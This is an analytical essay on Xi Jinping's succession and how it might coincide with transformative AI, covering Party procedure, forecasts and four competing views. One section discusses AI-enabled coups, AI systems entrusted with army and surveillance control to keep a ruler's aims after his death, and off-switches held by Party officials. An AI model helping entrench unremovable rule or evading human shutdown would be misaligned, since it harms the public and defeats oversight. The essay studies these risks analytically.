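# Xi Jinping's Succession and the Timing of Transformative AI

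## Xi's offices, the Party calendar and what is meant by transformative AI

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party, and through it China, since November 2012. He turned 73 in June 2026. His two predecessors each stepped down as Party leader after two full five-year terms. Xi is near the end of his third, has named no heir, and will probably begin a fourth in late 2027. Outsiders trying to estimate how long he will rule have little evidence beyond his age, the Party's calendar and whom he promotes or jails.

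The timing of transformative AI is even less certain than that of Xi's succession. Some forecasters expect AI that could remake economies and armies to arrive within Xi's next term, while others put it decades away, long after he is likely to have died. Chinese companies build some of the most capable systems in the world, so the succession and the arrival of transformative AI may well overlap. If they do, who rules China after Xi will depend partly on who controls Chinese AI at that point, and on whether anyone could then remove that person.

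### Xi's three posts

Xi holds three posts. As general secretary he heads the Party, as chairman of the Central Military Commission he commands the armed forces, and as president he is China's head of state. English-language reporting mostly calls him president, which is the weakest of the three posts. A Chinese president receives foreign leaders and signs laws that the legislature has already passed. In the 1980s Li Xiannian and then Yang Shangkun were president, while Deng Xiaoping, who never held the office, made the major decisions.

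The general secretary holds the power because the Party stands above the state. Ministries, courts, state-owned firms and the army all answer to Party committees, and the general secretary is at the top of that chain. Since 2018 the main body of the state constitution has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of the Chinese system. Before that, only the preamble mentioned the Party, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018).

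The same person does not always hold all three posts. Deng's main formal post for most of the 1980s was chair of the Central Military Commission, and while in it he forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Jiang Zemin, Deng's eventual successor, stayed on as the commission's chair for almost two years after Hu Jintao replaced him as general secretary in November 2002. A new leader who became general secretary without also chairing the commission would have much less power than Xi has now.

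Until 2018 the constitution limited a president to two consecutive terms. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed the limit in a package of amendments that passed by 2,958 votes to two, which let Xi stay on as president after 2023 and keep all three posts. It was the only constitutional term limit on any of them. According to *President Xi's Second Term*, an analysis on the Japanese site Nippon.com, the people around Deng who drafted the 1982 constitution limited the top state posts to two terms but exempted the military chairmanship. The Party leadership was limited to two terms only by custom, which Xi broke in October 2022.

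Scholars friendly to Xi defended the change by arguing that the same rules should apply to all three posts because one man holds them. That argument would equally support term limits on all three.

### The Party's bodies and how they choose a leader

On paper, authority in the Party comes from its members, who number more than 101 million. Every five years their delegates meet in a national congress, which the Party describes as its highest leading organ. According to China Daily's *National Congress of CPC* (2011), the congress hears reports, can revise the Party's charter, and elects a new Central Committee. The next congress will have 2,360 delegates, according to *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026), an explainer from the state news agency Xinhua. Local and departmental units elect the delegates and must nominate over 15 percent more candidates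 than there are seats. Officials examine each candidate's "political stance" before the vote.

The Central Committee has about 200 full members, plus alternates who fill vacant seats. Its full meetings are called plenums. Article 21 of the Party charter, as published in China Daily's *Full text of Constitution of Communist Party of China* (2012), requires the Politburo to convene a plenum at least once a year. The Politburo, which has about two dozen members, leads the Party between plenums. Its Standing Committee, currently seven men, is the inner group that runs things from week to week.

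The Central Committee, rather than the party congress, elects the general secretary at its first plenum after each congress. In 2022 the new committee met on 23 October, the day after the congress closed, and elected Xi for another five years. It also elected a Standing Committee whose other six members are Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi (Brødsgaard et al., *The 20th Congress of the CCP*).

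In practice, the sitting leaders choose the new leaders in the months before a congress, and the Central Committee ratifies their choices. The formal procedure still matters because the committee can use it at any time. In June 1989, midway between two congresses, a plenum dismissed Zhao Ziyang and elected Jiang Zemin in his place. Article 21 also allows a congress to be held early or late, with the Central Committee's term adjusted to match. The likely dates for a planned change of leader are therefore 2027 and 2032, but an unplanned one could come in any month if the people who control the Politburo are willing to call a plenum.

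### The fifth plenum and the expected fourth term

The current Central Committee held its fifth plenum in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. Gov.cn's *Communique of the First Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2022) reports that 203 full members attended the first plenum four years earlier.

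Of the committee's 205 full members, 43 were absent, mostly because of Xi's campaign against corruption and disloyalty. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern*, a Wall Street Journal analysis, ranks the turnout among the historic lows for such a meeting. The plenum also announced the expulsion of 33 Central Committee members, which *China investigates Shanghai Party chief in latest blow to political elite*, from the American broadcaster VOA, describes as the most at one plenum since 1978. The Central Committee would formally elect Xi's successor if he died before the congress.

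The plenum's main business was a resolution on Party discipline. It also decided that the Party will hold its 21st congress in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Most reporting assumes the autumn, when the last several congresses took place. Hürriyet Daily News reported that some analysts had wondered before the plenum whether Xi would take the title of Party chairman, which Mao Zedong held. State media still called him general secretary in November.

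Hardly anyone expects Xi to retire at the congress. CNN's Sylvie Zhuang calls a fourth term "all but certain" in *Key Chinese Communist Party figure placed under corruption probe as purge escalates*. The sinologist Xulio Ríos told the Spanish news agency EFE that he also expects Xi to stay on, but that the lack of a designated heir strengthens the case without settling it. Ríos's caution is better justified, because the expectation rests heavily on the lack of an heir, and a leader who wanted to keep his plans secret would also have no visible heir a year before the congress.

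The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen argued in Foreign Policy that Xi has no generally recognised successor and that one is unlikely to emerge before the congress, if then; Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* reproduces his argument. The usual explanation for the lack of an heir is that anyone Xi named would become a rival. China watchers had mentioned Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, as a possible successor, but on 24 November 2026 Xinhua reported that the Party's discipline inspectors were investigating him. Of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022, he is the fourth to fall, after two generals and the former Party chief of Xinjiang.

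### Xi's age at the dates that matter

Xi's birthday is in June, so he will have had that year's birthday before an autumn congress opens. The dates for 2032 and 2037 assume that the Party continues to hold a congress every five years.

| Date | Event | Xi's age |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2027 | 21st congress; a fourth term would begin | 74 |
| 2032 | 22nd congress; a fourth term would end | 79 |
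| 2035 | The Party's target year for "socialist modernization" | 82 |
| 2037 | 23rd congress; a fifth term would end | 84 |

The year 2035 falls in the middle of what would be Xi's fifth term, so he would need a fourth and a fifth to be in office then, unless the Party changed its calendar. According to an analysis in The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, his emphasis on 2035 is a reason to believe he means to stay at least that long. The analysis also notes that Mao was 82 when he died.

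The 2035 target is limited evidence of how long Xi intends to rule. In 2017 he also announced the goal of making China a "strong modern socialist country" by the centenary of the People's Republic in 2049, when he would be 96. Party leaders set targets for years when they don't expect to be in power, and 2035 may be one of them. Xi's age is a much better guide than the targets, but it gives only a range. He could plausibly rule past 2035, and he could also fall ill next year.

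### Four terms for the AI timetable

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term came into use around 2016 among people who fund and study AI safety. Because it refers to AI's effects, a system that could do most office work would not be transformative during the years that companies, ministries and armies might take to reorganise around it.

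Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about how skilled those humans should be, whether "most" means nearly all, whether physical work counts, and whether the AI must also be cheaper than they are. Two people whose dates for AGI are twenty years apart may therefore differ only in how they define it.

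The automated coder is a narrower milestone from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It means an AI able to replace all the human coders at a leading AI developer. A company could have one while hospitals, farms and infantry battalions went on much as before. Forecasters care about it because coders help build AI, so a developer that had automated their work might reach the later milestones faster. How much faster is in dispute, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

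In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the forecasts depended heavily on the milestone. The pooled answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could, without human help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50 percent date for when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2116.

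That is a gap of 69 years, and it is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every job fairly soon afterwards. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap either. The difference in wording seems to explain most of it. The dates are three years old and predate a great deal of progress, so they are too out of date to rely on. Still, a date for "advanced AI" means very little until the forecaster has said which milestone it refers to. Xi would be 94 in 2047, but an automated coder might arrive while he was still in his seventies.

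The last term, the decisive moment, is a period in which control of the most capable AI systems could settle who holds power for a long time. Very capable AI is necessary for this but probably not sufficient. One group's systems also have to be far enough ahead of everyone else's, or matter enough inside one country, that whoever controls them can defeat their rivals. If several rival governments had equally good systems, AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did without a decisive moment between them. The moment could also arrive before the wider economic change, for instance if AI became very good at surveillance or at breaking into computer networks while most workplaces were still adapting to it.

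A handover is just as hard to date. It begins when Xi loses effective control, which in a long illness might happen months before he gave up any title, and it ends only when a successor is secure in the job. If Xi gave up the general secretaryship but still directed his replacement, that would not count as a handover. The handover and the decisive moment are therefore both periods, possibly years long, and they can overlap even if they begin on different dates.

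Xi will probably be giving the orders on the Chinese side if the decisive moment for transformative AI comes before he hands over power, but if it comes afterward, they will come from a successor whose name outsiders can only guess at. This raises the question of which is likelier to come first. If the two coincide, it also matters who commands China's most capable AI while the leadership is in doubt, and whether the resulting system of rule lasts or breaks apart.

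## Four views on whether the timing matters

The timing of Xi's succession and of transformative AI matters only if it changes who makes the big decisions about Chinese AI, or how long the results last. There are four main views on this. The first is that Xi will make the decisions himself. The second is that the handover will happen during the AI transition, so the decisions will fall to whoever wins the struggle to replace him. The third is that the Party would handle AI much the same way under any leader, so the timing matters little. The fourth is that AI could let whoever rules China at the decisive moment stay in power more or less indefinitely.

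Hardly anyone has written about Xi's succession and AI together, and there seems to be no published study that connects the succession to the timing of advanced AI. Specialists in Chinese elite politics have done careful work on how Xi might leave office, but very little of it mentions AI. People who write about AI and political power mostly discuss dictators in general or treat Beijing as a single actor. The closest recent work is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and sets out five ways this could shift power between the United States and China. A change of leader might belong under one of them, "downstream political effects", but the summary and introduction don't discuss who would be ruling China at the time.

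The arguments below take some premises from succession specialists and others from AI writers. Often neither group has endorsed the inference that connects the two sets of premises.

### Xi decides

This view assumes that the decisive moment for AI will come within the next several years, when Xi will probably still be in office. He dominates the Party so thoroughly that he would make the most important choices, such as whether to race the United States and whether to accept limits on AI if Washington offered them. Nobody around him could overrule him. His goals and his willingness to take risks for them would then matter more than any ministry or plan. An American decision to slow down would therefore be partly a bet on Xi's character.

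The full argument, including AI, circulates mostly in informal online discussion among people who worry about AI risk. China specialists support its separate steps. Guoguang Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, calls a forced resignation "highly unlikely" because he sees no serious challenge to Xi's leadership. Willy Lam of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that follows Chinese politics, expects Xi to keep all three of his posts until the congress of late 2032, according to Newtalk's *學者：中共五中全會為21大鋪路 習近平料連任3職未見接班人* (2026). Lam disagreed with commentators who thought before the October plenum that Xi might have to give up one of them.

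In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese elite, explained why nobody overrules Xi. The Politburo Standing Committee used to make the major decisions. Its members were nominally equal, so they could argue with one another, and they sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. Under Xi, most decisions moved to "leading small groups", committees on particular subjects. The other members of the groups he heads, mostly vice premiers, ministers and provincial governors, are all his juniors and don't debate policy with him. He receives a briefing book of options and picks one. In Shih's words, "the decisions he makes basically become law".

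Shih's account also suggests where this view is weakest. Whoever writes the briefing book has a lot of influence over Xi's options, and Shih isn't sure that Xi understands the details of technology policy. Shih thinks Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to beat the United States.

Officials can also fail to carry out Xi's orders. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that Neil Thomas, Lobsang Tsering and Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society Policy Institute warn against confusing Xi's dominance with omnipotence, pointing to the difficulty of controlling a party of about a hundred million members. In a speech that a Party journal published in October, Xi himself said that officials were ignoring some directives and misapplying others. He could therefore order an AI programme to slow down and not know whether it had.

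Even if Xi makes the decisions and his orders are followed, it is hard to predict from his character what he would do. Shih doesn't think he is a gambler, since he had been in power for 12 years without attempting to take Taiwan. Patel objected that the zero-COVID lockdowns were reckless. Shih thought they were closer to a cautious policy that Xi kept up for longer than necessary. On Shih's reading, Xi might be slow to take a dangerous gamble with AI, but also slow to abandon an AI policy that had clearly gone wrong.

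Thomas recalls in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* that many people wrongly assumed Xi would be a fairly liberal leader because his family had suffered in the Cultural Revolution. Thomas also expects that if Xi rules for life, his decisions could become more personal and volatile. A judgement of his character made in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how he would act at 80.

### A struggle decides

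The second view depends on both events being drawn out. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. The AI transition lasts for years, so it is a wide target for a handover to hit.
2. The contest to succeed Xi also lasts for years, because it starts well before he goes.
3. Xi leaves no heir strong enough to take over unopposed.
4. Control of the most capable AI becomes something the contenders fight over, or fight with.
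5. The winner therefore decides what China does with it.

Succession specialists provide the second and third steps. *After Xi*, a study by McGregor and Blanchette for Australia's Lowy Institute, begins with the scholar Myron Rush's 1962 remark that a dictatorship's succession crisis "casts a long shadow before". It describes four scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. In the first, which didn't happen, Xi retired at the 2022 congress. In the others, he retires in 2027 or 2032, rivals remove him, or he dies or becomes incapacitated. McGregor and Blanchette think it all but certain that he would go on ruling informally even after a planned retirement.

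Xi's succession may already be affecting Chinese politics. The New York Sun's *Xi Jinping’s Intimations of Mortality* quotes the political scientists Tyler Jost and Daniel Mattingly, who think it could be more than a decade before Xi steps down but expect the next few years of Chinese politics to be "defined by the question of succession". If they are right, the succession struggle could overlap with the arrival of powerful AI while Xi is still in office.

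Thomas expects no strong heir for reasons beyond the usual one, that an heir could become a rival. If Xi chose one ally, he would alienate the others. If he chose an outsider, all his allies might feel threatened and unite against the newcomer. The later he names someone, the weaker that person will be. Thomas concludes that the succession is "unlikely to be orderly or predictable".

Shih expects the succession struggle to be more brutal than the one after Mao's death in 1976. The veterans who settled that struggle had known each other for decades, whereas today's Politburo members come from separate bureaucracies and don't trust one another much. He suspects Xi prefers them that way. The purges have probably deepened the distrust. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to Infobae. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias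 of the Brookings Institution note in the same report that Xi has also purged his own allies, which makes it harder to rebuild a team he trusts.

A power struggle could begin before Xi dies. In *Terminal Authority*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe three possible conditions for Xi: in charge, diminished, and finished. They thought he was still in charge in mid-2025, but that a slide into the diminished condition "can no longer be ruled out". A diminished Xi would keep his posts while senior jobs stayed vacant and Party organs sent conflicting signals. For AI policy, this could be worse than a quick change of leader, because there might be nobody in Beijing able to make and keep a promise to Washington or shut down a dangerous project.

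The fourth step brings in AI and is an inference from these authors' work. Ajirotutu and colleagues list five sources of power inside the Party: the army, the security services, the central bureaucracy, the propaganda system and the old revolutionary families. They do not list AI. It could transform the economy and still be of little use in a fight that lasted less than a month. Mao's widow and her allies fell within weeks of his death, and in a contest that short the support of the leadership's bodyguards would probably matter more than AI. AI would matter more in a long contest, where the contenders had time to use it to watch each other.

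Some evidence suggests Party leaders already worry about this. Shih told Patel that they are very afraid of someone, possibly inside the Party, using AI "as a tool to usurp the Party's power". Nothing in the succession studies comes as close to linking AI with succession. But Shih was talking about AI regulation, and he didn't connect the two when the interview later turned to succession.

If all five steps hold, the winner's approach to AI would be largely a matter of chance. Thomas draws on the historian Joseph Torigian, who found that personal prestige often matters more in such struggles than policy differences. Control of the security forces and the selection process also matters. None of these factors has much to do with whether the winner would handle advanced AI well.

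One objection is that Xi can see the danger as well as anyone. In a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, Christopher K. Johnson, a consultant who used to work on China for US intelligence, says Xi knows he must think the succession through. The journalist Chun Han Wong has argued that a smooth succession could determine whether Xi's vision for China survives him, so Xi has a strong motive to arrange one. Thomas takes Wong's argument seriously but thinks the political drawbacks may be too great. His reasoning is more persuasive for the next few years than for the 2030s, because Xi might weigh those drawbacks differently at 80.

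### The Party outlasts Xi

On the third view, the timing matters much less. Xi's successor will almost certainly be a senior Party official who has spent his whole career in the system and has strong reasons to preserve it. He will inherit the same rivalry with the United States and the AI plans that ministries and companies are already carrying out. China would therefore make roughly the same choices about AI as it would have under Xi.

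Thomas's Asia Society essay best supports the political half of this view. He calls continued Communist Party rule the thing "least likely to change after Xi". The officials around Xi have a vested interest in the system whether they like him or not, and Party officials did not give it up even after the Cultural Revolution. An opinion article in The American Conservative predicts that the transition will be one of the most dangerous periods since Mao, but that the political class is "likely to maintain control".

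This only partly contradicts the view that a struggle decides. Thomas expects a disorderly succession but also expects the Party to survive. A vicious fight over who leads the Party can leave it in power, as happened after Mao's death. The views differ on whether it would matter for AI who won.

The industrial half of the argument is that AI policy already runs through institutions that would survive a change of leader. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's centralised technology planning. He argues that success would bind AGI models to the way the Party governs. Rebecca Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that AI is also a key theme of the 15th Five-Year Plan, though she warns that committing fully to the technology doesn't guarantee success. DigiChina's *Forum* explains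 that the plan guides Chinese policy through 2030, so it covers more than half of Xi's expected fourth term. If he died in 2028, his successor would find the plan in force and thousands of officials working to meet its targets.

State-funded industries might help keep politics stable during a succession. Shih points out that quite a few Politburo members come from the military-industrial sector. After Stalin, he says, their Soviet counterparts supported whoever kept the subsidies coming, which stabilized politics but damaged the economy. Chinese AI developers and chip makers that depend on the state could do the same, and a new leader who needed allies could easily win their support by funding them. Shih doesn't apply the comparison to AI, so the extension is an inference.

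Johnson, who also co-wrote *Terminal Authority*, is one of the few people who have worked on both subjects. He published a piece on Xi's succession and one on AGI about two months apart in 2025. The succession piece asks, "Is the mortality of the regime tied to the mortality of the man?" It leaves the question open, but it describes a leader and a Party "machine" that depend on each other, and it predicts that the system will reduce Xi's power over time. That fits the view that the institutions will matter more than the man.

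The main problem is that the Party can survive while its policies change enormously. Mao's successors were Party officials too, and within a few years of his death they had abandoned much of what he stood for. Thomas thinks a successor would probably continue Xi's policies if China were doing well and depart from them if it weren't. He also expects foreign policy to change less than economic policy, because the rivalry with the United States would constrain any leader. AI policy doesn't fit clearly into either category, since it is partly about competing with the United States and partly about which companies get state support. The first part might survive a change of leader and the second might not.

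The policy that is meant to continue may also be less settled than it looks. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix that is still developing, and says AGI does not guide the AI community there as it does in Silicon Valley. Thomas expects the next leader to have less personal authority than Xi and to share more power. Even if the Party stays in power, a group that has to bargain might be slower than Xi to put resources into AGI, or slower to stop.

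### AI makes rule last

The fourth view is more about how long the decision would stand than who makes it. The clearest version of the argument is in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Totalitarian regimes have ended in the past because other countries defeated them, people inside resisted, or the leader died and his successors changed course. Advanced AI could weaken each of these forces. A state with far better AI than its rivals could deter or conquer them, and it could find and crush opposition earlier. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also says that AI "could solve the succession problem".

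The last claim matters most here. A dictator has always had to leave his power to another person, who might have quite different aims. On this argument, he could instead give an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network and direct it to keep pursuing his aims. He could use methods such as digital error correction, which detects and repairs accidental changes in stored data, to stop its goals from drifting after he died.

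A second line of argument concerns the people a ruler needs while he is alive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials can delay carrying them out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. If machines did enough of these people's work, a ruler could stay in power after losing their support.

AI might also help a ruler live longer, though this is more speculative, and 80,000 Hours mentions it half as a joke. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, television cameras recorded Vladimir Putin talking to Xi about extending human life, according to Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question*. There is no sign that Xi is planning his career around the prospect of a longer life.

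80,000 Hours explicitly connects AI to the succession problem, but for dictators in general, so applying the argument to Xi is an inference. Its writers put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what they call a highly simplified calculation, and say they are very uncertain. Their estimate is for a totalitarian regime that emerges, comes to dominate much or all of the world, and then entrenches itself indefinitely. It does not cover a ruler who used AI to make himself or his faction impossible to remove inside China for fifty years, which would not require world domination. That outcome is surely more likely, though nobody seems to have put a credible number on it.

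A ruler who wanted to use AI to control events after his death would also face a practical difficulty. Shih expects the Party to place people who can stop the system if necessary in every agency and company that uses AI. If those people are still there when the ruler dies, his successors can have them switch off his AI or turn it to their own purposes. If he removes them beforehand, nobody can stop the system if it goes wrong while he is alive. A cautious ruler might well keep them and give up on controlling events after his death.

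This view is compatible with the others and raises their stakes. If Xi is in charge at the decisive moment and AI does make rule last, his preferences could shape China long after his influence would otherwise have faded. If the moment comes during a handover, the contenders would be fighting for power they might never have to give up. Some of them would presumably know this, which could make them more willing to use violence. Models built to serve Party rule, as Johnson describes, might also preserve the Party without preserving any particular leader.

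### The questions that divide the views

The four views give different answers to the same four questions.

| View | How long does Xi last? | When does AI arrive? | Who would inherit control? | What does a leader's death do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi decides | Through the decisive moment, in good health | While he rules | Matters only after the main choices | Comes too late to change them |
| A struggle decides | His grip fails during the AI transition | Around the time of the handover | Whoever wins | Leaves control of AI open to a contest |
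| The Party outlasts Xi | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Someone with much the same aims | Changes the leader but not the policy |
| AI makes rule last | Matters if he holds power at the decisive moment | Fixes which ruler benefits | Possibly nobody, for a long time | May no longer end his rule or his aims |

The relevant question is how long Xi keeps effective control. Lam's forecast that he will serve until 2032 is about his titles, so it doesn't settle that question.

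**When does AI arrive?** If the decisive moment came in 2029, Xi would very probably still be in charge. If it came in the mid-2030s, a succession struggle would be much more likely, and by the 2050s someone else would almost certainly be in charge. A decisive period of fifteen years would probably include a handover, even if Xi was in good health when it began.

**Who would inherit control?** Outsiders have a poor record of guessing who will rise under Xi. Thomas notes that a 2017 Foreign Policy article claimed Xi had already chosen Chen Min'er as his successor, but by 2024 Chen had still not reached the Standing Committee. Less than four weeks before news broke that Chen Jining was under investigation, Lam described him as a favourite to become premier, according to Newtalk. The sinologist Xulio Ríos suggests watching Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice premier, but sees no conclusive sign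 that Xi is preparing him to take over. Shih describes Ding as the official in charge of AI, so he could have a claim both to succeed Xi and to control AI.

If Xi stays in power until 2037, the next leader may well come from a younger group. Deng Yuwen's article, reproduced by Fakti.bg, describes officials born in the early 1970s moving into provincial governorships, who would be in their mid-sixties by then. Xi's authority over AI might also be split among several institutions, with the security services, the army and the ministries each keeping the systems they already run.

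**Does AI change what a leader's death does to a regime?** This is the most important of the four questions and the hardest to answer. A bad choice by Xi or his successor could be disastrous either way, but a later leader would have a chance to undo what could be undone, unless AI lets the regime continue unchanged after its leader dies. In that case, the chance might never come. Past successions can show what usually happens when a dictator dies, but none of those dictators had an AI system that could keep governing after his death.

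## How long Xi is likely to stay in power

Xi might retire, be forced out by his colleagues, die in office, or become too ill to rule. Only retirement is likely to follow the Party's calendar, and the others could happen at any time. Most writing on Xi's tenure is about his intentions, on which there is little disagreement. In an Asia Society essay, Neil Thomas expects Xi to rule until he dies. But Xi is 73, so even if he intends to rule for life, he may have three years left or twenty.

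### Why Xi has not named an heir

Thomas argues that if Xi named a successor, officials who expected to outlast Xi would start cultivating the heir and taking cues from him. Xi would begin to look like a lame duck, even if the heir obeyed every order. The heir would also be dangerous to Xi in a crisis, because insiders who wanted Xi gone would no longer have to agree on a replacement.

Announcing an heir would also divide Xi's own followers. It would unsettle the lieutenants he had passed over, as well as lower-ranking officials, because those without ties to the heir would lose out to those with them. Thomas thinks such splits could make it harder for Xi to get the Party to carry out his decisions.

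Xi may also worry about what would happen to him after he steps down. Deng Xiaoping and Jiang Zemin both steered their successors from retirement, but Xi has banned that kind of "old person" politics, and the ban would apply to him too. His anti-corruption campaign has made him many enemies, so he may fear for his freedom as well as his policies. And he couldn't be sure what his heir really thought, just as few people saw what Xi was like until he had the job.

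Czin (2025) points out in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* that every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic, apart from Xi and his predecessor Hu Jintao, ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised. That record won't have reassured Xi, and an ambitious official might reasonably not want to be named heir.

The best argument on the other side is still Chun Han Wong's in *Party of One*, that Xi's project depends on a smooth succession. Without an heir, his followers may fight over the job and split the Party. A strong successor who shared his aims could prevent that and protect Xi's family.

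In *Forever Xi Jinping?* (October 2025), the consultant Christopher Johnson argues that Xi might yet design a handover of his own. Xi is preoccupied with the fall of the Soviet Union, which Johnson blames partly on a botched succession. One infirm leader in his seventies followed another until a desperate Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev. Johnson thinks Xi dropped the ten-year tenure because it had produced weak leaders and rampant corruption. He also rejects the comparison with Mao and Stalin that underlies much of the talk of Xi dying in office.

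Wong and Johnson explain well why Xi should want an heir, but he would still have to find one he could trust. Deng Yuwen writes on Fakti.bg that the successor must be strong enough to control the system, yet predictable enough not to turn that strength against Xi's legacy. Nikita Khrushchev deferred to Stalin, then denounced him after his death. Deng Xiaoping preserved Mao's official status while changing the system. Xi himself seemed moderate and cooperative when he was the heir. A weak successor wouldn't betray Xi, but probably couldn't protect his legacy either.

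Xi's heir has to be young enough to rule for a long time and experienced enough for others to obey him, and the New York Times report in Deccan Herald notes that such people get scarcer with each year Xi stays. Xi was 54 when he joined the Standing Committee in 2007. Anyone that age in 2027 was born around 1973 and belongs to the group now becoming provincial governors. Wang Hsin-hsien, a Taiwanese scholar of the Party, says in the same report that Xi distrusts officials he knows only indirectly, and as Xi ages, more of the candidates will be people he knows only that way. A leader can therefore have sensible reasons to postpone choosing an heir every year until he dies. Thomas suggests something similar when he says that immediate crises could "end up continually outweighing" the succession.

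### Retirement in 2027 or 2032

Czin thinks Xi is unlikely to retire at the 2027 congress, and that the real question is whether he will identify an heir. Xi has spent more than a decade concentrating power and has shown little interest in giving any away. When Czin wrote in August 2025, Xi was running out of time to prepare a successor. Xi has also taken apart the career path that used to produce leaders. None of the last three vice-presidents sat on the Standing Committee, and no civilian other than Xi has served on the Central Military Commission since he took charge of it in 2012.

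Wu sees no serious challenge to Xi and reaches the same conclusion, arguing that Xi would hardly give up a fourth term after abolishing the limit on his tenure to get a third. Before the last congress, Xi chaired the group that assessed candidates for the new Central Committee. The group held 13 meetings, and the teams it sent to the provinces interviewed an average of more than 1,400 people each. Wu sees no indication that the method will change for 2027, so Xi will very probably oversee the selection of the committee that decides whether he stays.

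For Czin, the main sign that Xi planned to leave would be a civilian born in the 1960s or later who sits on the Standing Committee and also becomes a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xi became a vice-chairman in October 2010, two years before he took over. The post matters because an heir who can't command the army doesn't last, and Czin cites Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang as evidence. Al Majalla suggests another sign, a younger member of the Standing Committee becoming vice-president, but treats it as the least likely of the outcomes it considers for 2027.

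Johnson warns that looking for the old signs of an heir won't work, because Xi spent five years as an apprentice to a leader he thought was failing and is unlikely to put anyone else through that. This is a fair objection to some of the signs, such as the vice-presidency, which was a convention that Xi can replace. It is much less convincing against the military post. Johnson himself calls it an "iron law" that a leader must at least be able to work with the army, so a real heir would still need some military standing.

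By that test, nobody was in line at the end of October 2026. Johnson had noted that plenums are occasions for such moves, and that Xi's own promotion to the military commission came at a fifth plenum. After the fifth plenum of 2026, the commission still consisted of Xi and one general, according to Infobae. Wu expects one more plenum just before the congress, and a new Standing Committee and military commission immediately after the congress. If the new commission has no civilian vice-chairman, a planned handover in 2032 would still be possible, but Xi would have to start preparing an heir during his fourth term or hand over to someone who had not served an apprenticeship.

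If Xi retired in name only, that wouldn't count as a handover. Al Majalla raises two ways he could do this, by transferring only part of his authority, as Deng did, or by taking a new office above the existing ones.

A 5 percent chance of a real retirement at the 2027 congress seems about right, though some specialists would go lower. The chance for 2032 is much harder to estimate. Thomas expects Xi to rule for life, and Deng Yuwen has predicted for several years that he will stay until about 2037. Johnson's argument is stronger for 2032 than for 2027, since Xi will be 79 by then. The estimate below uses 20 percent for 2032, which is only a judgement.

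### Removal by his own colleagues

If anyone removes Xi, it will probably be people close to him. Thomas cites Milan Svolik's finding that insiders brought down two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers who lost power by force or pressure. He also cites Yuhua Wang's finding that elites killed, deposed or otherwise forced out almost 60 percent of the Chinese emperors whose reigns didn't end in natural death. Both figures are shares of the rulers who fell, so neither gives the chance that a ruler falls in any particular year.

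Wu's "dictator's dilemma" explains why the danger might grow with Xi's power. Before Xi, officials could tell from age rules roughly when to expect promotion or retirement. Under the best-known rule, "seven up, eight down", leaders could stay on at 67 but had to retire at 68. Xi bent the rules to keep the people he wanted, so officials whose careers stall can now blame him personally. Wu counted 30 members of the current Central Committee purged by October 2025, or 8 percent, compared with 4.8 percent at the same stage of the committee elected in 2012. The higher rate is surprising because Xi supervised the selection of the current committee himself.

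Purges on this scale could mean that Xi is strong or that he is frightened. Czin thought in 2025 that they showed strength, because the victims came from an outer circle of people Xi had promoted but did not depend on. He wrote that losses in the inner circle would be a better sign of trouble, and he counted General Zhang Youxia, whose father had served alongside Xi's father in the civil war, as part of that circle. Zhang has since lost his seat on the military commission, which is a sign of trouble by Czin's test.

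Czin and his Brookings colleague Allie Matthias still expect a fourth term, according to Infobae, though they warn that Xi may become more isolated. That seems right for now, because a leader who can dismiss his most senior general without visible resistance is not about to fall. A military plot would also be hard to organise at present. Thomas and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 military officers elected as full members of the Central Committee in 2022 had been purged or had disappeared, according to the Korea Times' *What to know about China's plenum* (2026). Still, Thomas had listed a purge of Xi's closest allies among the things that might provoke a revolt, along with a depression or a failed war, so the risk has probably gone up a little.

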